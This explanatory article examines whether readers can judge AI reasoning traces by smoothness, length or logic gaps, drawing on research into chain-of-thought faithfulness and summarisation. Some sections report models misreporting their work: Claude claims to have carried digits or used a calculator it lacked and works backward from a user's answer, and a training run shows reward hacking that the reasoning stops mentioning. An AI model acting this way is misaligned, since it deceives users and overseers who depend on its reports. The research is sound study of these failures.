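# Warning signs of unreliable AI reasoning, and whether users can read them

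## What users see of a model's reasoning, and three signs said to mark it as unreliable

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. Many of these models now work through a question in writing before they answer it. *Thinking*, a guide for software developers from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail. The extra work improves performance on mathematics, programming and other tasks with many steps. When users can see this text, they can also use it to judge the answer.

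People who worry about AI errors have suggested warning signs, which are features of the visible text that supposedly mean an error or a misleading explanation is more likely. The three discussed here are reasoning that runs too smoothly, reasoning that is too long or too short for the question, and reasoning that skips a step. A warning sign is useful only if it accompanies faults and an ordinary reader can notice it. Researchers can test both conditions by experiment.

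### Trace, summary and post-hoc explanation

Suppose a user asks whether 221 is a prime number. Before answering, the model might write: "Not even. Digits add to 5, so not divisible by 3. Doesn't end in 0 or 5. 7 × 31 is 217, no. 11 × 20 is 220, no. Looks prime. Wait, 13 × 17 is 221. Not prime." This text is the reasoning trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought. A reasoning summary is a shorter, tidied version, such as "Checked small divisors and found that 221 is 13 times 17." The user might then ask how the model knew, and the model might reply with a short lesson on factors. That lesson is a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification written after the answer.

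A model can give a post-hoc explanation without being asked a follow-up question. In a sample from Anthropic's guide, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the model reaches 21 in its thinking text before its reply starts to set out the method. Much of the "showing your work" in ordinary chatbot replies is probably post-hoc in this way, though it may still be a good argument for the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) objects to calling such text an explanation at all, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the output, and argues that it should be used to prompt critical thinking in the reader.

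Models can leave out what actually led them to an answer, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) warns against reading the trace as a record of where the answer came from. The paper calls this tempting reading a "provenance explanation". Researchers call reasoning faithful when it does include what led the model to its answer, though faithful reasoning can still be wrong.

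### What the main products show in late 2026

Most users never see a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers who build on them get a summary only if they request one, while ChatGPT shows its users a summarised chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that a separate summariser model reviews the text and keeps harmful content from being shown.

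Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Any thinking text a developer receives is a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. The newest Claude models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it, and several of them may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. In the Claude app, a summary appears in an expandable "Thinking" section above the response. Occasionally, safety systems flag something in the text, which then breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes the same division, in which the model generates full thoughts but Google releases only a summary of them.

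DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an exception. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its V4 models return the chain of thought itself alongside the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, also produce the raw chain of thought, though OpenAI advises people who build chat products on them not to show it to users.

Companies have changed their minds about how much of a model's reasoning to show. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in early 2025, it showed Claude's thought process "in raw form", partly because it thought this would make the answers easier for users to understand and check. It now summarises the reasoning, and gives preventing misuse as a reason. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* noted that OpenAI has cited competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the full text.

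As a result, what researchers can study differs from what most people read. Palod and colleagues took real traces for their experiment from DeepSeek's R1 model. To imitate products that show summaries instead, they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, summarise those traces. A finding about traces may not hold for summaries written by another company's summariser.

### Smoothness that comes from the summariser

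The summariser also affects how the reasoning reads, and in early 2025 OpenAI explicitly aimed to make it easy to read. When the company began showing fuller summaries for its o3-mini model, a representative told eWeek that the raw text stayed hidden because "it's hard to understand". A processing step would simplify overcomplicated explanations, remove unsafe material and translate the result into the user's language. In TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI said the step "simplifies any complex ideas". Some users complained that they wanted the full text. OpenAI may well have changed its summariser since then.

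It is harder to say how much doubt is lost when reasoning is summarised. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) measured this in a related task, where models summarised dialogues that contained an unresolved ambiguity. In 62.5% of the summaries, the ambiguity appeared to be settled. Only 5% carried over a wrong hypothesis, so the more common problem was lost doubt. These percentages should not be applied to summaries of reasoning, but they show that models can drop doubt when they summarise.

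Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, but a path that the model tried and gave up may not count as one. In the example of 221, the summary left out the moment of error in the trace ("Looks prime. Wait"), although nobody had set out to mislead. A user who finds no hesitation in a summary cannot tell whether the model never hesitated or the summariser cut the hesitation.

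Users also can't reliably judge the length of a model's reasoning from what they see. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI says the reasoning for a single response can take anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Anthropic warns developers that the number of tokens it bills will not match the number they can see. A four-line summary may represent pages of reasoning. A summary can also omit a step, so the reader sees a gap that isn't in the full trace.

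### The three signs

Published warnings about AI reasoning tend to be more general than a list of signs. *Unreliable narrators*, which Alona Fyshe wrote for the Canadian AI institute Amii in July 2026, reviews experiments on whether models report their reasoning faithfully. Fyshe concludes that nobody should use chain of thought to ensure safety, or even rely on it to debug performance problems, but she does not name features of the text for readers to look out for. Google gives developers nearly the opposite advice. When a response is not what they expected, it tells them to analyse the thought summary carefully and use it to steer the model towards the right result. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can treat the summary as a hint, change the prompt and see whether the output improves, even if the summary is not a true record of the reasoning.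 Readers who must decide whether to believe a single answer have no such check.

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), an academic's post of 27 November, is closest to the advice about smoothness. Illingworth argues that the fluency of these tools makes every answer sound right, and recommends opening the original source of every number and claim one means to repeat. This check relies on the source instead of the AI's text. The three signs are more ambitious because they are meant to let readers detect faults from the text itself.

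An explanation is too smooth when it answers a hard question without any doubts or dead ends. Suppose a shop owner uploads two years of accounts and asks why sales fell in March. The model writes, "Sales fell because the February price rise drove customers away. They recovered once the discount began." The weather, a late Easter or a new competitor might also explain the fall, but the text gives no sign that the model considered any of them. The same answer would be unremarkable for an easy question, so the reader has to judge how hard the question is before using this sign.

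Mismatched complexity is reasoning far longer or far shorter than the question needs. For example, a tenant might paste in a twelve-page lease, ask whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and see one line of reasoning: "The lease allows deductions, so yes." Another user might ask how many days there are in April and see six paragraphs on the history of the calendar. OpenAI's documentation contains a mild case, in which the sample question asks for the capital of France. The reasoning summary takes four sentences, in which the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm and decides to avoid fluff. The answer is six words long and correct. One harmless sample proves little, but it shows that the sign can appear when nothing is wrong.

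The amount of reasoning also depends on settings readers may not know about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let developers turn the effort up or down, and within a given setting the models adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the request. Google's guide suggests that looking up a fact may need no thinking, and recommends a high thinking budget for competition mathematics. Short reasoning might therefore mean that the model was responding to an easy question, or that the developer chose a low setting to save money.

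A logic leap is a conclusion that does not follow from the step before it. An example is "This medicine is safe for adults at one tablet. A ten-year-old weighs about half as much as an adult. So half a tablet is safe for a ten-year-old." The argument needs the unstated premise that the safe dose depends on weight alone. Researchers call this gap an omission, meaning a missing premise or inference that the conclusion needs. Every readable argument leaves something out, and a reader who knows the subject will fill in a harmless gap without noticing it. An omission is serious when the missing piece is false or in doubt, and recognizing that takes some knowledge of the subject.

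### Three faults that the advice runs together

"Unreliable" can mean that the answer is wrong, that the explanation leaves out what led to the answer, or that the model was unsure and the text doesn't show it. Examples using the number 221 can show that each of these faults can occur without the others.

In one version, the model reaches 13, calculates that 13 × 16 is 208, finds 13 left over and concludes that 13 does not divide 221. It reports exactly these steps, adds that it is unsure of the last division, and answers "prime". The answer is wrong, but the explanation is faithful and the user can see the model's doubt.

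Suppose the user had mentioned that a teacher says 221 is not prime, and that this remark changed the model's answer, which would otherwise have been "prime". The model confidently replies "not prime, because 13 × 17 = 221" and doesn't mention the teacher. The arithmetic is correct and the confidence is justified, but the explanation is a false account of how the model reached its answer.

In the last version, the model writes "I recall that 221 is composite" (not prime), and it did produce the answer by recall. But if the user asked the same question ten times, the model would say "prime" four times. The answer is right and the explanation is faithful, but a reader has no way to know how likely the model was to answer "prime" instead.

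Each fault has to be detected differently. To find a wrong answer, researchers compare it with the right one. To find an unfaithful explanation, they usually change something in the prompt, such as the teacher's remark, and check whether the answer changes without the explanation mentioning what was changed. To find hidden uncertainty, they ask the same question many times. A user who sees only one reply has done none of this. Because the faults differ, a sign might also work for one and fail for another. Smoothness, for example, could be a fair clue to hidden uncertainty without indicating whether the answer is right.

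### How to test a sign

Two rates measure how well a reader spots flawed explanations. Suppose a reader sees 100 explanations, 20 of them flawed, and flags 12 of the flawed ones and 24 of the 80 sound ones. The hit rate, the share of flawed explanations flagged, is 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound explanations flagged, is 30%. Both rates are needed because a reader who flags everything has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing flawed explanations from sound ones.

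The base rate is the share of the cases a reader sees that are flawed, here 20%. It doesn't depend on the reader's skill, but it affects how often a flag turns out to be right. Experimenters usually set it much higher than it would be in a good product. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI answers wrong because if the AI were nearly always right, people who trusted everything would look like good judges.

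Some signs, such as the length of the reasoning, come in degrees, and any cut-off between normal and suspicious would be arbitrary. For these, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer ranks above a random right one on that sign. Suppose three wrong answers came with 900, 600 and 300 words of reasoning, and two right answers with 500 and 200. The wrong answer has the longer reasoning in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC of length is five sixths, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every wrong answer ranks above every right one.

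This measure is a poor fit for the advice about length, which treats both very long and very short reasoning as warning signs. If wrong answers cluster among the longest and the shortest texts, word count could score near 0.5 and still be informative. Hard questions also tend to produce longer reasoning and more mistakes, so length may correlate with errors across a whole test but be of little help to someone looking at one question.

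Computers can do all this counting without a human reader, but for smoothness there is an old reason to doubt that people can see the sign. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and they have repeatedly found that people mistake it for other qualities, such as truth. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, and the repeated statements gained credibility. Repetition makes a sentence easier to process, and so does clear print. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against a white background, and people more often judged the legible ones to be true. People can also mistake ease of reading for understanding, so a clear explanation can leave them overconfident in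 their grasp of the subject.

People who follow advice to distrust smooth reasoning must therefore treat as a warning something they normally find reassuring. They may also be looking for a difference that does not exist, since Palod and colleagues point out that false AI output often matches correct output in tone and fluency. Illingworth had asked Claude to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change, and the summary stated that poetry boosts memory by 27%, though the study had not looked at memory. The summary sounded confident, the exact figure made the claim seem checked, and Illingworth caught the error only from having written the paper.

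## Explanations that leave out how the answer was reached

Comparing Illingworth's invented statistic with the paper showed that it was false. But an explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In the earlier example of the teacher's remark, a user could recheck that 13 × 17 = 221 without learning why the model had changed its answer. Researchers have found such omissions by looking inside a model, planting hints in its prompts, and comparing what a model wrote during training with what it did.

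### How Claude added 36 and 59

The clearest example is a simple addition problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents it for general readers, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, was asked for 36 + 59 in one word, it replied "95". When asked to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 in the tens column. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95.

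Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find out how the model had done the sum, but a model's internal activity is hard to read. A language model computes with huge arrays of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features". Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6. For any prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features had contributed to the model's answer.

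The graph for 36 + 59 showed two parallel routes, neither of which carried a 1. One route estimated the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. The other route combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they do, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

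The researchers drew a second graph for the chat in which Claude described carrying the 1, to check whether the model used a different method when the sum came up in conversation. They found the same features active.

A graph based on a substitute could still be wrong about the original model, so the researchers also intervened in the original. One test used a citation to the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active when the model filled in the publication year of volume 36, apparently because the journal's volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as one would expect if the feature supplies the last digit.

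Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between method and explanation to the way models learn. Training adjusts a model's internals until it adds correctly, by whatever method works. The model learns to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe carrying the 1, so its explanation doesn't have to match its calculation.

Claude's account was a post-hoc explanation, produced after the answer. It would do no harm to a pupil learning addition, but it would mislead someone deciding how far to trust the model. A user might infer that a model which carries correctly when adding two-digit numbers will also do so with twelve-digit numbers, but Claude did not reach its answer by carrying.

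### Working backwards from the user's answer

In a second experiment, the reasoning came before the answer, so the reasoning could in principle have produced the answer. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot work out that cosine directly. The user also said they had done the problem by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and got 4.

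In the graph, features for the user's answer of 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which gave 0.8. The model had worked backward from the user's answer to get 0.8, then presented it as a step toward that answer. The true cosine, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78. Few readers would object to 0.8, because a cosine can be any number from −1 to 1 and the multiplication that follows is correct.

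Lindsey and colleagues tested this account too. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user claimed to have found, Claude's written reasoning consistently ended at the new number.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Claude actually computed the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Its text included some second-guessing. This fits the advice about smoothness, since the sound reasoning was the reasoning that wavered, but two problems are too few to support a general rule.

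Claude also misdescribed how it got the cosine when the user hadn't suggested an answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They called this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth. They also cautioned that their method might have missed some computation, such as a guess informed by which cosines are most common. A reader could have caught the false calculator claim only by knowing which tools the model had. Many chatbots can now run code, so the same claim from one of them might be true.

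These experiments show that such omissions happen, but they provide very little evidence of how often. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. They also chose the cosine problem with a clear idea of what they might find. Anthropic says that understanding a single graph takes a person a few hours, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. The graphs also do not explain why the model used the user's answer.

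### Planted hints

An easier test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers change the prompt, as with the teacher's remark, and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest account of the reasoning's role, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. If two prompts lead to much the same reasoning but different answers, something other than the written reasoning must be affecting the answer.

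In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models that reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Amii's review, they added small hints to the prompt. A typical hint in such tests is "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If a model answers C without the hint and A with it, the hint probably changed its answer, and reasoning that never mentions the professor leaves out the deciding factor. Chen and colleagues found that models often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.

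Models do not always answer the same question in the same way, so a model may switch to the hinted option for reasons other than the hint. Suppose that 70 answers move to the hinted option when researchers add hints, while about 10 move to each of the other wrong options. Roughly 10 of the 70 would then have moved anyway, and leaving the hint out of the trace in those cases conceals nothing. Researchers therefore check that models switch to the hinted option more often than to the others. They can estimate how many switches the hints caused, but they can't be certain about any single one.

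How much a trace reveals also depends on the model and the hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scored how well an observer could follow what was influencing a model. With the professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, and Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary chat model, scored 43.9%. The largest gaps appeared when the prompt offered information from an unethical source. There Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, beat the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 43.8 percentage points, and DeepSeek's R1 beat its V3 by 32.8. Someone who has learned from one chatbot what a trustworthy explanation looks like may therefore be badly misled by another. (The scores take in more than whether the model mentioned the hint, so 81.7% does not mean that QwQ mentioned the professor 81.7% of the time.)

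In the same work, the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67–76% of cases, and many of them still did not mention the hint. Earlier researchers had counted all such cases as faithful. Faithful reasoning need not mention something that made no difference to the answer, so treating every unmentioned hint as a fault would make models look more misleading than they are. Still, counting these omissions as faults has some merit, because a model may have weighed the professor's opinion and rejected it, and a reader might want to know.

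The test has become harder to use with newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 relied on the clues in prompts much less than its predecessors had, and in some settings hardly at all. This is an improvement, but it leaves researchers with little to measure. If a hint changes only 5 answers out of 1,000, any estimate of how often the model mentions the hints that sway it is based on only five traces. Planted hints still seem to work on some later models. Even when a model rarely switches its answers on the test, its explanations may still be incomplete, because the influences that matter to a user, such as a leading question or a preference mentioned ten messages ago, may not be among the hints that researchers planted.

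### Training that cleaned up the text

Tests with planted hints show what a trained model leaves out of its explanations. Google has reported a case in which the training itself made a model's explanations leave out more.

Developers train reasoning models partly by scoring their attempts at many tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes a model scores well without doing the task. For example, it might write a program that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected outputs, but does nothing useful with any other input. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results.

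During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the model was learning to do its tasks properly. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

A made-up scoring scheme shows how this can happen. Say that a correct-looking solution earns 1 point, that a proper attempt at a difficult task succeeds 30% of the time, and that a hack always fools the grader. A proper attempt then earns 0.3 points on average and a hack earns 1. Now the developer deducts 0.9 points whenever the reasoning mentions a hack. Hacking openly then earns only 0.1, less than a proper attempt, but hacking without mentioning it still earns the full point. Training will favour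 the silent hack, and a larger penalty won't change that, because the silent hack never incurs it. To make the model stop, the developer has to detect the hack in the solution. The model doesn't have to intend any deception for this to happen, because training just makes high-scoring text and behaviour more common.

Google compared the run with a similar one after it had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which suggests that direct pressure on the text caused their decline in the first. It is less clear whether that pressure also caused the 26% rise in hacking. Training that rewards successful hacks can make them more common with or without a penalty on the text, and the comparison Cheng quotes covers only the mentions.

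The written reasoning also kept more of its value than the 61% fall in hacking vocabulary suggests. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, the model mentioned about 89. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 by the end, and the model would mention about 80 of them. On this rough calculation, openly mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. The model may have used fewer or different words for each hack. Someone reading its reasoning at the end of training would still have had a chance to notice almost two thirds of the hacks, but someone searching for particular words would have found far fewer.

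The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Developers can avoid putting such pressure on the text, but that may not be enough to keep it informative. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. A developer could therefore overlook this ability while users were already reading the model's explanations, although the ability is not evidence that a model uses it to hide anything.

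### How much an incomplete trace can reveal

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes the common assumption that written reasoning makes a model's decisions understandable. It estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that built chain of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so, as did 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. These samples are small, but in both fields a false account of a decision could hurt someone. Lindsey and colleagues also say that relying on a model's written reasoning may not be acceptable in medicine.

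*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) is the main reply, from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but argues that people have gone too far in concluding that the text is useless for monitoring AI. Most safety work needs only enough information to notice a problem, not a record of every step. METR suggests thinking of the text more as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning than as a story about how the model reasons.

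A person multiplying 347 by 682 on paper leaves out a lot, such as how they know that 7 × 2 is 14, but writes down the partial products to keep track of them. If a model likewise needs to write out its work to complete a task, the essential steps should appear in what it writes, even if no one has trained it to explain itself. In controlled arithmetic problems, models seem to start without an answer and work out partial answers as they write.

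METR tested the idea with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. *June August 2025 progress report* (METR, 2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. The kind of clue matters because a model can follow a note saying "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. If the note gives the answer in a cipher with several steps, the model will probably have to write out the decoding steps.

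This largely reconciles METR's result with the hint experiments. Following a professor's opinion requires no intermediate steps, and Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 to 59 and divide 4 by 5 internally. In those experiments, the model left out things it did not need to write down. The same reasoning suggests that a penalty on the text would be less likely to hide complicated hacks than simple ones, although Google's figures do not distinguish between them.

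*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends chain of thought on different grounds, arguing that some of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests is incompleteness. Any short text about a large computation has to leave things out, and a missing hint does not make the rest of the text false. This defence is reasonable when a trace skips a routine step, but less convincing when it omits what decided the answer. If the answer would have been different without the professor's name in the prompt, the user most needs to know about the name's influence, and calling the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful does not make it more useful.

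METR's result is also less encouraging for ordinary users than for developers. Its automated monitor was checking for the use of a clue, but users generally don't know what to look for, and most of them see a summary from which another model may have removed the relevant line. The result may apply to fewer tasks over time, because the more a model can do without writing, the fewer tasks require it to write out the essential steps. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

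### Why smooth text gives so little away

In the addition example, readers cannot detect the omission from the explanation's style, such as a suspicious lack of doubt. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would read exactly the same if it had come from a system that really did carry the 1. When faithful and unfaithful explanations are identical, a reader must either flag both or accept both, so the hit rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate.

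Google's training run is the best evidence here that cleaner text can accompany worse behaviour. But the researchers could see the change only because they had the model's reasoning from earlier in the run and could inspect its solutions separately. A chatbot user sees only one version of the text. If it doesn't mention a shortcut, the model may have taken none, or it may have taken one and left it out.

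Smoothness might still be a useful warning sign when a faithful explanation would normally show some struggle, as may be the case with the square-root problem. To test this, researchers would need to compare the smoothness of many faithful and unfaithful explanations of equally difficult problems. The experiments described here were designed to find omissions and did not test whether smoothness predicts them.

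Users can, however, borrow one of the researchers' methods. Someone who has told a chatbot what they think the answer is can start a new conversation and ask again without saying so, or suggest a different answer. In the cosine problem, this would have shown that Claude's result followed the suggestion each time, which the written steps left out. Answers may differ by chance, so a single changed answer proves little. The method also works only for influences the user has thought to remove.

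## Length and hesitant wording as predictors of a wrong answer

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly is also the cleanest way to test whether long reasoning goes with wrong answers, because differences in length can't come from one question being harder than another. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, ran such a test on four reasoning models. Each model answered 90 problems from mathematics competitions and 198 multiple-choice science questions, 20 times each. For every question, they compared the shortest trace with the longest and with one picked at random.

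### Several attempts at one question

On the mathematics problems, the shortest trace was the best bet for all four models.

| Model | Shortest trace right | Random trace right | Longest trace right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

These results support distrusting very long reasoning, but not the advice to distrust short reasoning. For each model, accuracy fell more from the random trace to the longest than it rose from the random trace to the shortest. An unusually long trace is therefore stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an unusually short one is of a right answer. The science questions showed the same pattern, with accuracy gaps of about 8 to 13 percentage points between the shortest and longest traces.

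*ShorterBetter* (2025) reports a similar result for two small models trained on R1's output. Each model tried each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems where a model had both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were on average about 5,500 tokens longer for one model and 5,900 for the other.

Length is probably more a symptom of trouble than a cause. Hassid and colleagues counted words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait", "hmm" and "however". R1-Distill 32B averaged 95 of these words in correct solutions to the mathematics problems and 352 in wrong ones. Long traces contain more of every word, but even among traces of similar length, correct ones usually had fewer of these. A model that has started down a wrong path may keep switching approaches, and each switch adds text.

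### Answers to different questions

Chatbot users seldom have 20 attempts to compare, so a more realistic test pools answers to many different questions and checks whether the wrong ones tend to have longer traces. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for six reasoning models and ten sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to medicine. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on specialist academic questions to 0.81 on trivia. Across the six models, length was about as informative as asking the model how confident it was.

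A score of 0.73 leaves many exceptions. On the four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, but their lengths overlapped substantially across the two groups.

When results are pooled, difficulty also confounds the comparison, since hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, gives the analogy of a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and is often right without watching the student.

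Hassid and colleagues sorted the mathematics problems into easy, medium and hard thirds by how often each model solved them. Llama-Nemotron's correct answers averaged 5,300 tokens for easy problems and 12,400 for hard ones, while its wrong answers to easy problems averaged 11,100. A reader who distrusted every answer over 12,000 tokens could easily reject right answers to hard problems and accept wrong answers to easy ones.

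Devic and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by using 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Among problems with the same rating, length still predicted wrong answers better than chance, so it provides information that the rating doesn't. But this control is partial, because two problems that GPT-4o rates alike may not be equally hard for another model.

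Length stops predicting wrong answers on questions that a model can rarely answer. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, and accuracy fell as the traces grew, by 6.2% per extra 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult collection of questions from many fields, they got about 9% right, and length made no visible difference to accuracy. Hassid and colleagues found something similar in the hardest third of their science questions, where right answers took as many tokens as wrong ones or slightly more.

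How well length predicts a wrong answer also depends on the question format. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from eight models. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. One reason is that a model can guess the right option. Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the four-option science questions right. If it solved 18.1% of the questions and guessed the rest at random, it would get another 20.5% right by luck. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and nothing in the trace could distinguish those from unlucky ones.

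Length also did worse on unfamiliar tests. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, the largest drop of any signal for six of the eight models. Outside mathematics, the relationship can reverse, with longer traces scoring higher. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with the shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The effect was weak, though, and for most of the models it could have been due to chance.

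### One long trace and nothing to compare it with

Suppose a user asks a model how many ways there are to seat eight guests if certain pairs refuse to sit together. The model shows its full 12,000-token trace and gives a number. The user has only this one attempt.

What the user can infer depends on how the model does on other questions. The made-up figures below cover 1,000 questions and follow the pattern Hassid and colleagues found. A trace counts as long if it exceeds 10,000 tokens.

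| Questions | Right, short trace | Right, long trace | Wrong, short trace | Wrong, long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 722 | 38 | 16 | 24 |
| 200 hard | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The model gets 140 of the 1,000 questions wrong, or 14%. Of the 202 answers with long traces, 104 are wrong, or 51%. A long trace is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but not to reject it, because the answer is still almost as likely to be right as wrong.

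A long trace is much more informative if the user also knows that this kind of question is easy for the model. It then raises the chance of an error from 5% to 39%, compared with only 50% to 57% for a hard question. The sign therefore works best as people usually describe it, as long reasoning on an easy question. But the user must then know how hard the question is for the model, which may differ from how hard it is for a person.

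The user also needs to know what trace length is normal for the model. On the mathematics problems in Hassid and colleagues' test, randomly chosen traces averaged about 11,200 tokens for R1-Distill 32B and about 19,000 for the full R1. A 12,000-token trace would therefore be ordinary for R1-Distill 32B but short for the full R1.

A user can ask the same question again in a new conversation and compare the answers. Agreement between them is a better guide than length, since it was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's experiments, but it doesn't prove the answer is right. When two versions of the model Qwen3 reasoned before answering, two wrong attempts at the same MATH-500 problem gave the same wrong answer about half the time.

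### Words that go with errors

The wording of a trace can also signal a wrong answer. For each common word in the traces, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared the model's accuracy when the word appeared with its average accuracy. When DeepSeek-R1 used the word "guess" on Omni-MATH, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with its average of 72.5%, a ratio of 0.42. The word was a much weaker warning for Claude, with a ratio of 0.80. Both models were also less accurate than average on both benchmarks when their traces contained "complexity", "stuck" or "hard".

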